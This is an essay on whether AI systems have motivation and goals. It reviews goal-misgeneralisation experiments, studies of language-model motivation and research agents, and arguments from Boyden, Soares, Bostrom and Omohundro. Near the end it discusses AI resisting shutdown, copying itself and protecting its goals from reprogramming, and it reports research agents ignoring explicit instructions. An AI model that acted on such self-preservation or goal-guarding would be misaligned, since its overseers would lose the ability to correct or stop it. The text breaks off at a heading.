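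Jebari and Lundborg also argue that punishment in machine training is much narrower than pain. A program punished for losing at chess would need a new loss function before it could learn Tetris, whereas pain teaches animals to avoid many different things. Human ratings are more like pain, since a rater can mark down a bad sonnet as easily as a bad timetable. Many companies now want to build a general agent, so it is little comfort that only someone who wanted one would build it.

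### What training rewards and what the system pursues

A system's goal can differ from what its training rewarded, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed with simple video games. Patel inferred a goal from training when he suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, so he may be wrong.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places, it still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Going right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned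 to go right.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains capable in a new situation but seems to pursue something other than what training rewarded. To distinguish this from mere incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path through a level, which they write as τ. One is that it is an agent pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it is a "device" that is not optimising anything. The probability of the path on the first explanation is a sum over all the rewards it might be pursuing:

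p(τ, if an agent) = Σ p(τ, if pursuing R) × p(R)

Here p(R) is how likely we thought R was before we saw the path. Suppose the agent runs past the coin to the end of the level, and we had thought it equally likely to be pursuing the coin or the right-hand end. If the path has a probability of 0.01 for an agent pursuing the coin and 0.8 for one pursuing the right-hand end, the sum is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.405. If a device would take that path with a probability of 0.05, the path is about eight times more likely for an agent. The agent has misgeneralised if a goal better explains its behaviour but the behaviour earns little reward. This is close to Dennett's test of whether the intentional stance gives good predictions, though Langosco and colleagues worked out the probabilities explicitly only for a simple grid world.

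An agent's score in CoinRun can be a misleading sign of whether it wants the coin, because an agent that doesn't care about coins will still run into many of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. But to vary the training this way, the designers had to know that the coin might not be at the end of the level. It would be harder to notice every case in which a human rater would believe a false answer or disbelieve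 a true one.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth collecting. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys earned it nothing, and collecting them first reduced its return because discounting makes a chest worth less the later the agent opens it. The agent had learned to pursue keys, which were useful in training as a means of opening chests, even when they were no use.

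The agents that hoarded keys or ran past coins had goals of their own in the sense that no designer, user or prompt specified those goals. Running past a coin doesn't serve anything the programmer intended, which conflicts with Samuel's view that a machine's intentions must be the programmer's or derived from them.

It is less clear that such an agent has a desire. Langosco and colleagues mention that it might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, though further experiments favoured the simpler idea that it was moving right. They also found that the part of the system that chose actions had learned a different goal from the part that estimated how well things were going, so there may be no single answer to what the agent wanted.

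### Asking models how motivated they are

We can ask language models how motivated they are, though we have reasons to doubt their answers. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation to do more than 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. Ratings tended to be high for programming tasks and low for repetitive ones, such as counting from one to a billion.

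The ratings were also fairly consistent. When the researchers asked each model again, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. For four of the models, the second rating differed from the first by about five points on average, but for Llama 3.1 the average difference was 16 points.

A language model graded the answers, and models also did better at the tasks they rated more highly. The correlation between ratings and overall performance was between 0.33 and 0.41, depending on how and when the researchers asked about motivation, so the ratings accounted for roughly 11% to 17% of the variation in performance. But some of this could have nothing to do with motivation. No chatbot can count to a billion in one answer, so a model that gave impossible tasks low ratings would show a positive correlation even if motivation had no effect on its performance.

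The choice test is better evidence. In separate sessions, Nahum and colleagues gave the models pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it, then stopped them before they could start. The models were more likely to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. When its choice changed, the ratings did not differ significantly. The ratings are therefore some guide to what the models will do, and not only to what they will say. But unlike in Ryan and Deci's free-choice method, the models had to choose one of the tasks, so preferring one doesn't show that they wanted to do either.

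Nahum and colleagues then tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence or so before the task. In one case, they told the models that the task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard". Discouraging prompts like this lowered the models' ratings and made their answers shorter and worse. When only one task in a pair came with such a prompt, the models strongly avoided that task. Encouraging prompts raised the ratings but had mixed effects on the quality of the answers.

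Obedience would explain some of these humanlike results just as well as motivation would. An assistant told that there is no point in trying hard may try less hard because it treats this as a hint about what the user wants. Other results suggest that the models were echoing what people write. Four of the five responded more strongly to the threat of losing money than to the promise of gaining it, as people often do, although none had any money to lose. They also described themselves as highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they cannot do.

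Models know enough about human motives to imitate them. *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out why a character did something or what they would do next. GPT-4o did best, with 81% correct. It was also one of the five models that Nahum and colleagues asked about their own motivation, so at least some of the ratings came from a model that could make a good guess at what a person would say.

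Nahum and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they were motivated, not that motivation exists inside them. The five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) were well behind the leading ones when the paper appeared in March 2026. Newer models might give more consistent answers, or might have learned to give more modest ones.

### How hard models try

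We can also ignore what models say and look at whether they do their best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". This is narrower than goal-directed behaviour as we have understood it so far, because it concerns how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They measure it as a fraction:

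goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If it builds 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

To estimate how well a model could do the task, Everitt and colleagues test its ability on each part separately and simulate the result of combining those abilities. In one test, the model only has to estimate a block's height from measurements with a typical error of 10%. It can improve its estimate by measuring repeatedly and taking the average. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is about 0.8 cm for one measurement but about 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen.

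Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, even though the tasks never involved more than five blocks. They could estimate heights reasonably well when that was the whole task, but often took too few measurements when it was only the first step in building something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

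This doesn't show that models want nothing, since people also cut corners on things they want. It also doesn't show that the models wanted something else. They may just have picked up a habit of not measuring a block sixteen times, because hardly anyone would write out all sixteen measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested the models in March and April 2025. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the results of their own actions. Developers have since relied heavily on reasoning models for agents, so the findings may not apply to the systems people use now.

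A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that an agent coped well when the researchers changed its task without making it harder, and when it had to achieve one thing in order to achieve another. But irrelevant things that looked like goals affected it. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, so the study combines tests of behaviour with probes, which check whether information about the goal can be read from the network's internal activity.

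### Consistent preferences

Everitt and colleagues chose the goals in their tests, so their results can't show whether a model has any others. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for preferences that nobody specified. It claims that language models have coherent value systems that emerged in training, and that these "go beyond simply parroting training biases".

Preferences are coherent in this sense if we can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the system always prefers the outcome with the higher number. We can't do this for someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. The paper also examines a stricter condition, that the utility of a gamble should be the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If tea has a utility of 10 and water 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 5. Someone for whom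 coffee has a utility of 6 should then prefer coffee to the gamble.

If models were answering at random, we wouldn't expect their preferences to fit together like this. But a system can have coherent preferences and not act on them. Someone may have a firm ranking of European cities and never visit any of them. To show that a model has a goal, we would also need to see it act on its preferences when no one has asked about them.

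Some evidence also suggests that models' preferences are not very coherent. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) cites a finding that a model systematically rejected harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted torturing one for the same purpose. If torture is worse than harassment, no sensible set of utilities would give those answers. The model may have learned a strong aversion to one word. But people also give strange answers about things they have learned never to say, and a few inconsistencies don't show that their other preferences are unreal.

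### Statistical tendencies and played roles

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would deny that these are preferences. They describe a language model as taking a random walk through a network of possible continuations, sampling each token from learned probabilities. They think training on human feedback makes a model behave as if it had preferences, but "merely adjusts statistical tendencies" and gives it no goals of its own.

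This may be a fair account of how a model produces text, but it doesn't rule out goals. A stockbroker has goals even if Dennett's Martians can calculate everything he will do. An agent that finds its train to Turin whichever websites are down meets Bennett's condition, even though it chooses each token according to its probability. If desires are dispositions to act, we should expect them to be tendencies of some kind, so calling them statistical is not an objection.

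Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a better argument, though they use it mainly to make a point about knowledge. They deny that language models form beliefs. If desiring something means being disposed to do what you believe will bring it about, a system without beliefs can't have desires. But agents seem to have something like beliefs. They read an error message, change the line that caused it, and run the program again. Patel says in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that people who won't call this sort of thing a model of the world are defining the term by how they think one has to be built rather than by what it can do.

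The idea that a model's goals belong to the roles it plays is harder to dismiss. A commenter on *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that GPT-3, an early language model, could learn to imitate agents because this helps it predict what people write. For example, a model can better continue a letter from a tenant who wants his deposit back if it works out what such a tenant would say next. Given a different opening, the same model will write the landlord's reply and argue just as hard for keeping the money. It seems wrong to say that the model itself wants either outcome.

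Developers then train the model to play one role, a helpful assistant, nearly all the time. Patel thinks this training makes the model "a coherent agent with goals". It might instead only make the assistant the model's default role, which it plays unless something in the prompt suggests another. This would explain why the models in Nahum and colleagues' study answered so much like people, and why they seemed to want to work at an animal shelter.

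But a role can matter as much as a goal if the model has tools. An agent that plays a thief while it has access to a bank account really moves the money. In experiments on whether models resist shutdown or copy themselves, the models may likewise only be playing a role. A role might also become the model's own, just as people who start by acting brave sometimes become brave. If a model kept returning to the same aims whatever role the prompt gave it, there would be little reason to say it was only acting. The models that Nahum and colleagues tested did not show such stable aims, since one sentence was enough to change which task they chose.

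## Whether progress needs machines that want it

A model that changes its choice of task because of one sentence seems unlikely to finish a ten-year research programme on its own. Much of the appeal of claim (2), that something without motivation cannot drive progress by itself, comes from thoughts like this.

Ed Boyden gave a more careful version in a 2009 MIT Technology Review article responding to futurists who expect a "singularity" once machines can design cleverer machines. He worries that machines wouldn't bother to do this, even if they could.

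### Boyden's fixed point

Boyden thinks intelligence has little effect on the world without the ability to pursue a goal persistently, sometimes to the point of delusion. He finds it quite plausible that an advanced machine would resemble Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who uses his enormous mind mainly to sit around and complain. Such a machine might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, conclude that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games for the rest of its existence.

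Motivating only the first machine would not prevent this. It would also have to build motivation into its successor, including the motivation to do the same for the machine after that. Otherwise the series would end with the first machine that didn't care about continuing it. Boyden says the process could then reach a fixed point, which is a value that a repeated operation leaves unchanged. (If you keep pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians, the display settles at about 0.739, and pressing the key again makes no difference.)

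Boyden gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a machine working at full effort builds a successor twice as capable as itself, and a machine working at half effort builds one only 50% more capable. Suppose effort also halves with each generation. The table compares this with a case where people restore effort to 100% in each generation.

| Generation built | Effort, if it halves | Capability, if effort halves | Capability, if people restore effort |
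|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 25% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 4.22 | 16 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 4.48 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 4.76 | 1,024 |

If effort halves each generation, capability never rises above about 4.8 times its starting level. But this ceiling depends on how quickly effort fades. If effort instead falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, capability reaches 2, 3, 4 and then 5 times its starting level, and keeps rising slowly without limit.

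The example also doesn't explain why effort should fade. Boyden's bored machine has motives, since it prefers video games to engineering. Marvin isn't indifferent either, since he complains. A machine that wanted nothing would have no reason to stop designing successors once somebody had set it to work. Boyden describes the machine that gives up as "improperly motivated", so his argument is mainly a warning about the wrong motives.

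He has two other worries that depend less on boredom. The first is that a more intelligent machine can imagine more possibilities, which may distract it from its original goal or make choosing harder. The second is that things that simulate a motive's goal can hijack the motive, as drugs and email do in people. The curious agents that watched television static had this kind of problem, because the static earned them a reward meant for exploring.

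In the table's last column, people keep the process going by restoring the effort, so the machines don't need to pass on any motivation. So even if Boyden is right about a series of machines left entirely to themselves, research might not depend on the machines' motives. Whether it does depends on what motivation does in research and whether someone else can do that for the machines.

### What motivation does in research

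In research, motivation leads people to do at least four things: choose a problem, start work on it, persist when the work goes badly, and judge whether the result matters. One scientist may do all four, but often different people do them. A charity decides to fund work on malaria because its donors care about the disease. A professor picks the question, a student works on it for three years, perhaps mainly to get a doctorate, and referees decide whether the answer is worth publishing. If the research leads to a vaccine, the vaccine will work just as well even if the student never cared about malaria.

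People also have motives that have little to do with learning the answer to a problem. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematician named van Doorn who decided to finish some projects because AI might soon be better at mathematics than he was, and he said, "I want them to be mine." That was a good reason for him to do the work, but a proof by somebody else would have settled the same questions.

### Choosing problems

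Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Einstein and Infeld's view that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, since the solution may need only mathematical or experimental skill. They also note that language models' most creative outputs depend on careful prompting. On this view, the person who writes the prompt does an important part of the work.

Recent results in mathematics fit this description. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results, each settling or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. They came from GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI asked the model to try a number of open problems, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi. The post also quotes a claim that two other models have since settled one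 of the ten questions in an ordinary chat window. If so, those models already had the ability and only needed someone to ask them.

We can't tell from the ten results how often the model succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI admits it tried other major problems without success, but the company has not disclosed how many or how much guidance people gave the model. A fairer test would fix the list of problems in advance and count every failure.

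Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test like this on 1 September. It consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain that Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Each model works alone, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). By late October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

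The low score doesn't point to a lack of motivation, because the rules of the test supplied much of what motivation normally does: the problem, a reason to start, and 72 hours of working time. Choosing problems is also unlikely to slow mathematics down soon, since one person selected 68 difficult problems and had hundreds left over. Epoch AI says in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that AI has made "significant autonomous contributions" to research mathematics. That seems fair if "autonomous" refers to finding the proof, but people still decided what to prove.

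Leaving the choice of problems entirely to people may be harder in the natural sciences, where each result can change which question is worth asking next. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of the search for solid battery electrolytes. The program MatterGen can propose materials that meet a scientist's requirements. But scientists must first decide whether to ask for conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture, which depends on what currently limits the field and what their laboratories can test. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because software can check a proof within seconds, whereas making a new material can take months.

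People can choose the problems for AI to work on, but Bisht and colleagues also think that AI makes people worse at choosing. AI works best where there is plenty of data and something easy to measure, which draws scientists to such problems and may lead them to treat the rest as unimportant. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but the adoption of AI reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63%.

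Even when people choose the problem, a model may have few ideas about it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested this with 6,749 scientists. They took the central puzzle from each scientist's recent paper, removed the scientist's hypotheses, and had 26 models propose others. Each scientist then rated how novel, feasible, and likely to be true five of these were, and how willing they would be to adopt them.

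Models that answer without reasoning first tended to propose similar ideas. Reasoning models proposed more varied ones, but every model was less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect. Bao and colleagues' explanation is that scientists rarely publish negative findings, so models seldom see them in training. This is simpler than supposing that the models lack curiosity. If the researchers are right, the shortage of null hypotheses comes from people's lack of motivation to write up experiments that didn't work.

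Asking several models doesn't add much variety either. Bisht and colleagues had 12 leading models suggest ways to extend published papers, and measured how many of the suggestions were effectively distinct. Ten suggestions from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas in materials science, while one suggestion from each of ten models contained 3.6. In biology the numbers were 2.6 and 3.1. The researchers suspect the cause is training on human ratings, since raters tend to like what is familiar.

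These results don't imply that the missing ingredient is desire. Bisht and colleagues suggest training models on public reviews of research proposals, which record how experts judged an idea before anyone knew whether it would work. This approach treats choosing a problem as a skill that a machine could learn from examples.

### Starting and persisting

Starting work is the easiest part of motivation to supply from outside. A few lines of software can send a question every morning to a chatbot that looks unmotivated because it sits idle until somebody types. Agents can also start other agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The person who starts an agent may be a greater limit than the agent, since Fortune (2026) reports that most users still run agents sparingly and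 hesitantly.

Persistence is more difficult, because a research project can go wrong in ways that no one foresaw. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use per question, and powerful processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

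The agents were very persistent at engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported, and the writing hard to follow.

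Some of the failures do look like a lack of drive. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use it. When an AI reviewer never recommended accepting their drafts, they added caveats and made more modest claims instead of rethinking the research. A supervisor would probably question the commitment of a doctoral student who submitted a paper she expected the examiners to reject while she still had time and money left.

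At the original deadline, the agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject" and listed what they would try with more time. The researchers then did in effect what the supervisor might do and gave them another 24 hours. The personas agent used nine of those hours to test a new method, which failed decisively. The authors still rejected both papers.

One extra day is a small test, but it suggests that more effort would not have been enough. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to those of Kirgis and colleagues, and dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. A more determined agent with the same judgement might have spent longer on a weaker idea. But someone who badly wanted an answer might have been readier to start again. The research team disagreed about whether the failures came from a lack of creativity, poor judgement, or committing to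 a view too early.

The study covers only two questions. Its reviewers had already answered those questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. When the researchers repeated one experiment with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures occurred. They plan to test more recent models.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents need help to finish tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks, and nobody outside the company has verified the result. OpenAI doesn't say what the interventions were, so the figures don't show whether people supplied motivation, such as by telling an agent to keep going, or corrected mistakes, such as misread data.

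Machine learning often blurs the line between motive and skill. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence as a capability, alongside dexterity and adaptability, and describes simple artificial tests for such traits. In preliminary results, an adaptability test predicted agents' performance on a set of real programming problems, with a correlation of 0.95. If developers can measure a trait like persistence and train a model to have more of it, it makes little difference to progress whether we call it a motive.

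Institutions can also supply persistence. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for safety reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training on them fell by 59.2% the following week. Increased training on other models made up about 85% of the loss. OpenAI comments that computing power will naturally be put to other uses when new controls come in. No model had to want the research to continue, because the company had other projects and people who wanted to work on them.

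### Judging what matters

Someone also has to decide whether a result is any good. In mathematics, software called Lean can do part of this. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that Lean either accepts or rejects each of OpenAI's ten proofs, so we don't have to trust the model. But a mathematician still needs to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, and to judge whether the result matters. As of early August, none of the ten had been peer reviewed.

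Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. Bao and colleagues gave three AI systems the same hypotheses and rating instructions as the scientists. The systems' ratings correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 at most, partly because the systems gave nearly everything a middling-to-good score. Such ratings would give an AI system little help in telling promising ideas from dull ones.

But Bao and colleagues then trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. Given two biology hypotheses rated by the same scientist, the model picked the one the scientist considered more novel in 69% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For comparison, reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another about which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show that the model has better taste than a reviewer. But it did learn a good deal of scientists'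 taste from examples, presumably without caring whether any of the hypotheses were true.

A machine that learns people's taste also learns the faults in that taste. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A model trained to please them might have advised against some of the best ideas in the history of science. Bisht and colleagues mention Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a pattern that crystallographers thought impossible. Other scientists were hostile for several years, but he won the Nobel Prize in 2011.

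Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at deciding what to do next. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in research sessions with people's. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and choosing the next step is easier than choosing what to work on for the next five years. According to the same report, people are still better at deciding which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end.

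"Judging what matters" can mean predicting which results people will value, which is plausibly a skill, and one a machine can learn. It can also mean caring about the results oneself, which doesn't seem to be a skill. A result matters only if it matters to someone. If nothing matters to machines, as Boden thinks, a world with only machines might produce proofs and vaccines that were of no value to anyone. But in our world, a malaria vaccine matters to people who would otherwise get malaria, whatever the machine that designed it cares about.

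So people can supply what machines lack in each of the four jobs, but they may slow the research down. Suppose people spend 10 of every 100 hours of research choosing problems and judging results, and machines become able to do the other 90 hours of work instantly. The research still takes 10 hours, so it can go at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Decoder reports that it already applies at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

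This leaves a weaker version of claim (2). Machines without motives of their own can contribute a great deal to progress, but as long as people have to do some of the work, they will limit its pace. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. It also believes agents are speeding up its research considerably, though it warns that its measurements are preliminary.

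### Whether long tasks require wanting

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that machines can't become good at long tasks without coming to want things, at least in one sense. His 2023 forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* starts from two common observations at the time, that AI was bad at long projects, such as large-scale engineering, and that it didn't seem to want very much. Soares claims that these are more or less the same fact.

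Soares reasons that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long project completely in advance. A supplier may go bankrupt, or an experiment may give an unexpected result. To succeed anyway, a system must notice each obstacle, find a way around it, and return to the same target. If it changed targets every time something went wrong, it would rarely reach any of them. Soares describes this persistence as wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system.

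Soares notes that we wouldn't normally say a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to say it does. The blender would then meet Bennett's condition. Soares also claims less than Sutton, who thinks nothing is intelligent without a goal. On Soares's view, a system could answer short questions very well while wanting hardly anything.

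Critics object that a machine can plan without wanting the outcome. Suppose a woman restoring an old boat tells a language model every evening what went wrong that day and asks what to do next, and with its help she eventually finishes. The model has dealt with one obstacle after another over many months, which is what Soares says a long task requires. But the goal was hers, and the model would have told her how to sink the boat just as readily if she had asked.

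Soares could reply that the woman and the model together did keep returning to the boat. If she grew tired of asking, she could write a program that sent each day's problems to the model, prompted it for the next step and ordered a robot to carry it out. Together, the program and the model would then want a finished boat in Soares's sense, although the model itself hadn't changed. Agents work in much this way, so someone who looks for wanting only inside the neural network may miss it.

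The critics needn't deny this. Their point is that the owner can give the system a different target by changing a line of text, and a want that changes so easily is very different from a goal of its own. Soares's definition covers both, so his argument establishes less than its title may suggest. It supports the claim that successful long projects need something that keeps to a target. It doesn't establish that the target must belong to the machine, or that the machine would defend it. (Soares does think that a machine trained on long tasks may end up with a different target from the one its trainers intended, like the agent that ran past the coin.)

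This kind of wanting can be very limited, like AlphaZero's desire for a winning position. Chess is played on only 64 squares, so a program can be very good at it while ignoring the rest of the world. A system running a laboratory for a year would have to deal with suppliers, budgets, broken equipment and colleagues, because any of these could stop the work. Soares's argument is more convincing for tasks like that, because the system could safely ignore much less.

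Tasks have also become much longer since Soares wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. As he would predict, agents now work around obstacles much as a person would. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did this when their machines crashed. But the researchers had given them their target, and they didn't keep to it very well, since they ignored several explicit instructions.

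### The dilemma

If Boyden or Soares is right that progress needs motivation, people who want progress have a reason to build it into machines. Boyden recommends doing so and thinks we should work out now how one generation of machines could pass motivation on to the next.

Anyone who finds machines' lack of motivation reassuring should therefore hope that claim (2) is false. A reviewer of Soares's post describes two people who notice that language models don't seem to be trying hard to achieve long-term goals. One is worried about AI and feels relieved. The other is an investor who wants an AI that can found and run companies, and sees a problem to fix. If the investor succeeds, the first person's reason for relief disappears.

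So claims (1) and (2) are unlikely to both stay true for long. If machines have no motivation and progress requires it, companies that profit from progress will try to build motivation into machines. Both claims could stay true only if nobody was able to do this, or if everyone who could do it chose not to.

Researchers who describe what AI scientists lack often recommend adding it. Bisht and colleagues argue that present systems aren't built for autonomous discovery, but call it "a goal worth pursuing". They want future systems to recognise without instruction which questions are worth asking, and to maintain their beliefs and changing objectives throughout an investigation. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It intends this system to work under human supervision, and admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself.

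This can happen without anyone setting out to build a machine with desires. Whenever a machine becomes good enough at one of the four jobs, letting it do that job removes a delay. Agents already do much of the persisting, at least in engineering, and they start other agents. Researchers who find that they accept nearly all of an agent's suggestions about what to study next may stop reading them carefully.

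The dilemma is less severe if progress needs a different kind of motivation from the kind that would make a machine dangerous. A developer can train an agent to persist at an assigned task without making it care about anything or giving it a final goal that no one specified. Most of the evidence so far suggests that persistence and better judgement would help AI research more than caring would. People who think machines are safe because they feel nothing can accept this without alarm, but those who think machines are safe because they don't pursue outcomes with determination can't, since developers are trying to add that determination.

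People could also keep choosing the problems themselves and accept slower progress, which might still be very fast. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios, people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. But a company that waits for its people to choose each problem may fall behind a competitor that doesn't, and the better agents become at the rest of the work, the more progress the company loses with each hour of waiting.

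## Whether a machine without a survival instinct would be safe

Training an agent to be more persistent doesn't give it a wish to survive or to be in charge. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Facebook, think people worry about AI takeover because they overlook this difference. Writing in Scientific American in 2019, they asked why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and answered that it wouldn't. Their argument has three premises:

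- Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means, but not the goal.
- Animals try to survive, and some try to dominate others, because natural selection favoured ancestors that did.
- AI systems did not go through natural selection.

Zador and LeCun conclude that an AI system's intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it. Their argument is quite different from Boden's because they allow the AI to be sentient. They think a machine could feel a great deal and still have no interest in ruling anyone.

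Zador and LeCun support the first premise by comparing intelligence to horns, which also help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate. Orangutans and elephants are among the cleverest animals, but female orangutans don't seek dominance, and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

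These examples separate intelligence from the drive to dominate but not from the drive to survive, because an orangutan will run from a fire like any other animal. The argument about survival depends entirely on where the drive came from. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, also expects AI to have no instinct for self-preservation unless we let it evolve by blind natural selection.

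### Survival as a means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) agrees with Zador and LeCun's first premise. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

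Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to get things. He can therefore accept that a fully rational being would reject some goals, or that anyone who fully understood moral truths would be motivated by them, since a machine could be very good at planning without being rational in that richer sense. If he is right, a machine could become very clever without wanting to dominate us, but also without caring about us.

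Bostrom disagrees with Zador and LeCun in his second thesis, *instrumental convergence*. Some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. Survival is one of these, because an agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists then. Even a machine that doesn't value survival for its own sake would have a reason to preserve itself. So it might resist being switched off even if all three of Zador and LeCun's premises are true.

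Steve Omohundro had made much the same argument in 2008. He called these tendencies "basic drives" and argued that an advanced AI system will have them unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns, which helps them get many other things they want, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

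Bostrom thinks an agent has a more basic reason to protect its goals than to protect itself. If a machine's goal is to count sand and somebody reprograms it to count shells, the machine will survive but the sand will go uncounted. But a program that can copy itself loses little if one copy stops, as long as another copy with the same goal keeps running. People tend to feel that survival matters more, because staying alive is usually one of our final goals.

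### The coffee robot

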